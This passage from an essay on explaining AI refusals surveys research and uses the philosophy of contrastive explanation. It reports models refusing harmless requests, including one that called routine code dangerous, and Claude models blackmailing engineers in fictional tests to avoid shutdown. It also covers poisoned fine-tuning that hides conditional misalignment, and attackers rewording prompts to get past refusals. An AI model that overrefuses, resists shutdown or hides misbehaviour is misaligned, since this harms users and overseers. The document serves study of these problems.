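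Ludwig rejects Dretske's further claim that we cite structuring causes when we explain people's actions by their reasons. If we believed that someone had existed for only five minutes, we could still explain what he did by his reasons, even though he would have no past to learn from. Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing if he is timid or hit you if he is angry. Similarly, a model that has registered medical data may refuse, ask or send it, depending on its other instructions, so an account of its training that ties one cue to one response will often be too simple.

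### Training the model twice

In a rerun, researchers give two prompts to one model. To test a structuring cause, they train two models differently, keep everything else the same, and give both the same prompts.

Kim and Kim did this with the replies that teach models to refuse. These replies usually open with a stock refusal and go on to explain what is wrong with the request. The researchers took 256 such examples, made versions with the refusal alone and the explanation alone, and trained copies of four small models on each version. They then asked harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the share of these questions that two of the models refused at least partly:

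| Safety replies used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 60% | 48% |
| Refusal alone | 54% | 45% |
| Explanation alone | 35% | 24% |

Dropping the stock refusal prevented many false refusals, but it also slightly increased compliance with plainly harmful requests, from 0–2% to 2–6% on two benchmarks.

Much of the damage seems to come from opening every reply in the training data the same way, whatever the opening says. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the explanations, Llama refused 55% of the harmless questions, nearly as many as with a stock refusal. With 15 differently worded refusals in place of the single stock one, it refused 45%.

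They also tied the refusal to single words. In one version, only the replies to requests containing "shoot" opened with a refusal. The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88–90% for models trained without that link. This comes close to choosing which word triggers a refusal. The result for "money" is less clear. Tying the refusal to that word cut answers from 60% to 36%, but tying it to any of the other four words also cut them to 42%. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

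### Does a cure reveal the cause?

A training experiment can explain why one model behaves better than another without explaining why the original model misbehaved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's replies in the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Repeating some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

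Those figures show that training on reasons works better than training on good conduct alone. But a lack of reasons may not have caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the blackmail came from a gap in Claude's safety training. They also considered whether Anthropic's training in good behaviour, or some other part of the training, had accidentally encouraged it. At the time, the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so they think that a model acting as an agent fell back on text about AIs in its training data, including science fiction. In one of the tests, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it.

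Their case against the two rival explanations is weaker. They argue that further reinforcement learning kept improving the models' behaviour, but those runs used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so they are weak evidence on whether training in other skills, such as coding, had encouraged blackmail. Testing that would require training with and without the suspect exercises, the method Kutasov and colleagues themselves recommend for testing a suspected cause.

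Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran a more direct test on Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replies that he didn't. The researchers traced this to about 250 training examples that correct false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. When they retrained the model with fewer of these examples, it denied fewer true premises. Keeping the examples and adding others that accept true premises also worked, and every version still rejected over 90% of false premises. So a developer has two ways to reach the foil.

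Commercial developers seldom publish this kind of explanation, but OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. That personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains some of this. But the creatures had become more common from one model release to the next, so the company suspected training. It compared outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This did not explain why goblins also appeared in replies without the Nerdy instructions. When the company tracked both kinds of reply over the course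 of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit had spread from the Nerdy replies to the others.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only address the trigger, by instructing that model in its coding tool to avoid goblins. For later training, it addressed the structure by removing the reward. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm the explanation.

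A well-chosen foil can thus lead to an explanation of where the behavior came from, but usually only the developer can test that explanation. The search for causes can also go on indefinitely, since someone could ask why Tülu 3's developers included those 250 examples. A developer can reasonably stop at the first cause she can change.

### How far one case reaches

The manager's answer about one spreadsheet may not hold for the next. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, call an explanation *deeper* the wider the range of changes under which it still holds, which builds on Woodward's idea of invariance. They give the example of a plant whose height $Y$ depends on how much water ($X_1$) and fertiliser ($X_2$) it gets:

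$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants, and $U$ stands for unknown influences. The formula explains the plant's height, because it gives roughly the height the plant would have reached with a little more water. But the explanation is shallow, because the formula fails if the gardener gives the plant a season's water on the last day, while a theory of how plants grow would still hold.

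For Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation is deeper if it shows how the *same* plant would do in other conditions, not if its formula fits other plants. So it matters more for an overseer to learn how this model would treat other files than to learn that other models refuse too. They think the most important way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the Earth's surface, while Newton's laws also work on Mars because they include the planet's mass and radius. At the clinic, an explanation that included the number of patients as a variable would cover short lists as well as long ones.

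Hitchcock and Woodward also warn against relations that hold only at scattered points, comparing them to a broken watch that is right twice a day. A model's good behaviour can also hold in some contexts and fail in similar ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. On a standard set of questions, the model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. It also gave none when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

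Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If one request in 10,000 mentions fish or the sea, a developer who tested random requests would expect about one bad answer in every 115,000.

Further training can hide such a pattern without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models looked safe on ordinary questions, but when the prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code, they misbehaved about ten times as often, in only 0.41% of answers.

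Prohibiting a behavior can even trigger it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, the models almost never called themselves Hitler, but telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. This effect varied a good deal between training runs. An operator who responds to an explanation by adding a prohibition should therefore test the prohibition too.

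The road trip and the fishing trip make a good contrast, but the researchers knew to mention fishing because they had poisoned the fish recipes. An overseer who knows nothing about the training has no reason to pick that foil out of thousands. Knowing where a behaviour came from would give her a better idea of where else to look for it.

Without that knowledge, she can use a program to search for combinations of prompt features that lead to failures. Murray and colleagues built one that combines features such as "uses formal vocabulary" and keeps the combinations that produce the most failures. It found harmless requests that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. Rewording the prompts usually made little difference to the failures, so they weren't one-off results. But the program can find only patterns that its list of features can describe.

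### Explained and still wrong

Suppose the model that Kim and Kim trained to associate "shoot" with refusals declines to suggest where to shoot a good photo. They know what triggered the refusal and how the model learned the association. Few refusals will ever have a more complete explanation, but the explanation doesn't justify the refusal.

Philosophers separate the two matters by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a *motivating* reason is roughly one that the agent takes to favour an action and that guides her in acting. A *normative* reason is one that actually favours the action, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge. The encyclopedia's older entry gives the example of Galahad, who acts on false beliefs and crazy desires, so his reasons explain his actions but don't justify them.

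Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar in one of the cases Murray and colleagues found. A programmer asked for a function called purchaseVoucher that would work like an existing one for listing invoices. The model refused, calling the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". If that belief guided the model, it explains the refusal, but the request was routine programming.

People who ask "why?" about a decision often want a justification. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that someone whose credit card application is rejected by a computer wants reasons that would make the rejection acceptable, not only its causes. Some European regulators expect both. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board call for disclosing both the categories of data behind a decision and the reasons they are considered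 pertinent. An applicant who learns only that her postcode lowered her score still doesn't know why her postcode is considered pertinent.

A better foil helps here because justifying reasons can be contrastive too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of a host whose guests are vegetarian. Their diet is a reason to cook vegetable lasagna instead of roast duck, but not instead of mushroom risotto. Similarly, patients' privacy may justify refusing rather than emailing their diagnoses, but not refusing rather than asking, since a question would have protected the patients just as well. Once the foil is named, the manager knows which two actions to compare, but she still needs a standard for judging which was better.

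She can't avoid this problem by asking why the model refused "rather than doing the right thing". In van Fraassen's terms, that question presupposes that the refusal was wrong, which is what she needs to find out. Two managers could agree on every cause of the refusal and still disagree about whether it was right, because one cares more about privacy and the other about missed appointments.

The opposite mistake is to accept a good justification as an explanation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as the law often requires of officials. This would let a court or a manager judge whether a decision was acceptable. But a model could defend a refusal with an excellent argument that played no part in producing it, and that argument would justify the refusal without explaining it.

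An overseer should therefore record the two separately. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that the record of a decision include how it arose, the rule that supports it and the authority behind it, because people can't contest a rule that isn't written down.

### Who should get the answer?

The manager wants to know what change would get her reminders sent, and someone trying to extract dangerous instructions wants the same kind of answer. If a model reports that it refused because of the phrase "without getting caught", he will delete the phrase and try again. The more precisely an explanation identifies what made the difference, and the easier it is to check, the more it helps him.

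Disclosure matters first for people who have done nothing wrong, because someone who doesn't know why a system turned her down can hardly challenge the decision. In 2010, the Supreme Court of India grounded the duty to give reasons in natural justice, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this duty applies to administrative decisions regardless of what tools assisted them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that reasons partly make up for the public's inability to watch decisions as they happen, which matters more when a machine makes thousands of them an hour.

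Secrecy may also do little to stop a determined attacker, who can change a few words at a time until the model complies, as CELL does. An honest user is more likely to give up. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their search program, but they released it because they expect it to help developers who run it before a launch more than it helps attackers. That expectation holds only if developers run the program and fix the problems it finds.

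However, without an explanation, an attacker must send many requests to find one that works, which gives the provider more chance to notice him. On the most dangerous subjects, even one success may be unacceptable. An explanation can also reveal someone else's medical data. Kim and Kim compromised by publishing their test prompts and results but withholding detailed validation data that people could misuse.

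The risk of explaining a refusal depends partly on the difference-maker. If the clinic's model refuses because it would be emailing diagnoses, the manager can get it to comply only by leaving them out, which makes the mailing safe. If it refuses because of the column heading, anyone who learns this can rename the column and send the diagnoses anyway. A refusal that responds to the actual danger is therefore much safer to explain than one that responds to a word, unless it depends on a fact the model can't check. For example, if the model says it would have answered a doctor, the next user can falsely claim to be one.

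A different foil can also make an answer safer to give. Someone who asks for the lethal dose of a medicine doesn't need to hear what wording would have gotten the model to answer. The model could instead explain why it refused when it could have discussed safe doses, or simply offer to discuss them. But that replaces the person's question with an easier one, so the model should also say that it is holding something back.

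*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates explanations by purpose. An explanation can show what influenced an outcome, justify the standard behind it, tell the person how to correct it or have it reviewed, or name whoever approved it. The paper also allows access to vary by person where security, privacy or trade secrets are at stake. For a refusal, an anonymous user could learn the general concern and how to get a person to review the decision. The operator would get the exact trigger and the reruns that established it, and an auditor under a duty of confidence would get evidence about training.

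Developers' rules that let a model withhold its reasons make sense for an anonymous user, but much less sense for an operator, who has to decide whether to change the instructions. The clinic's manager is both, and the model may be unable to tell her from a stranger using her account by her messages alone. The provider could give her the fuller explanation through a separate login, where it can check who she is and record what she asked.
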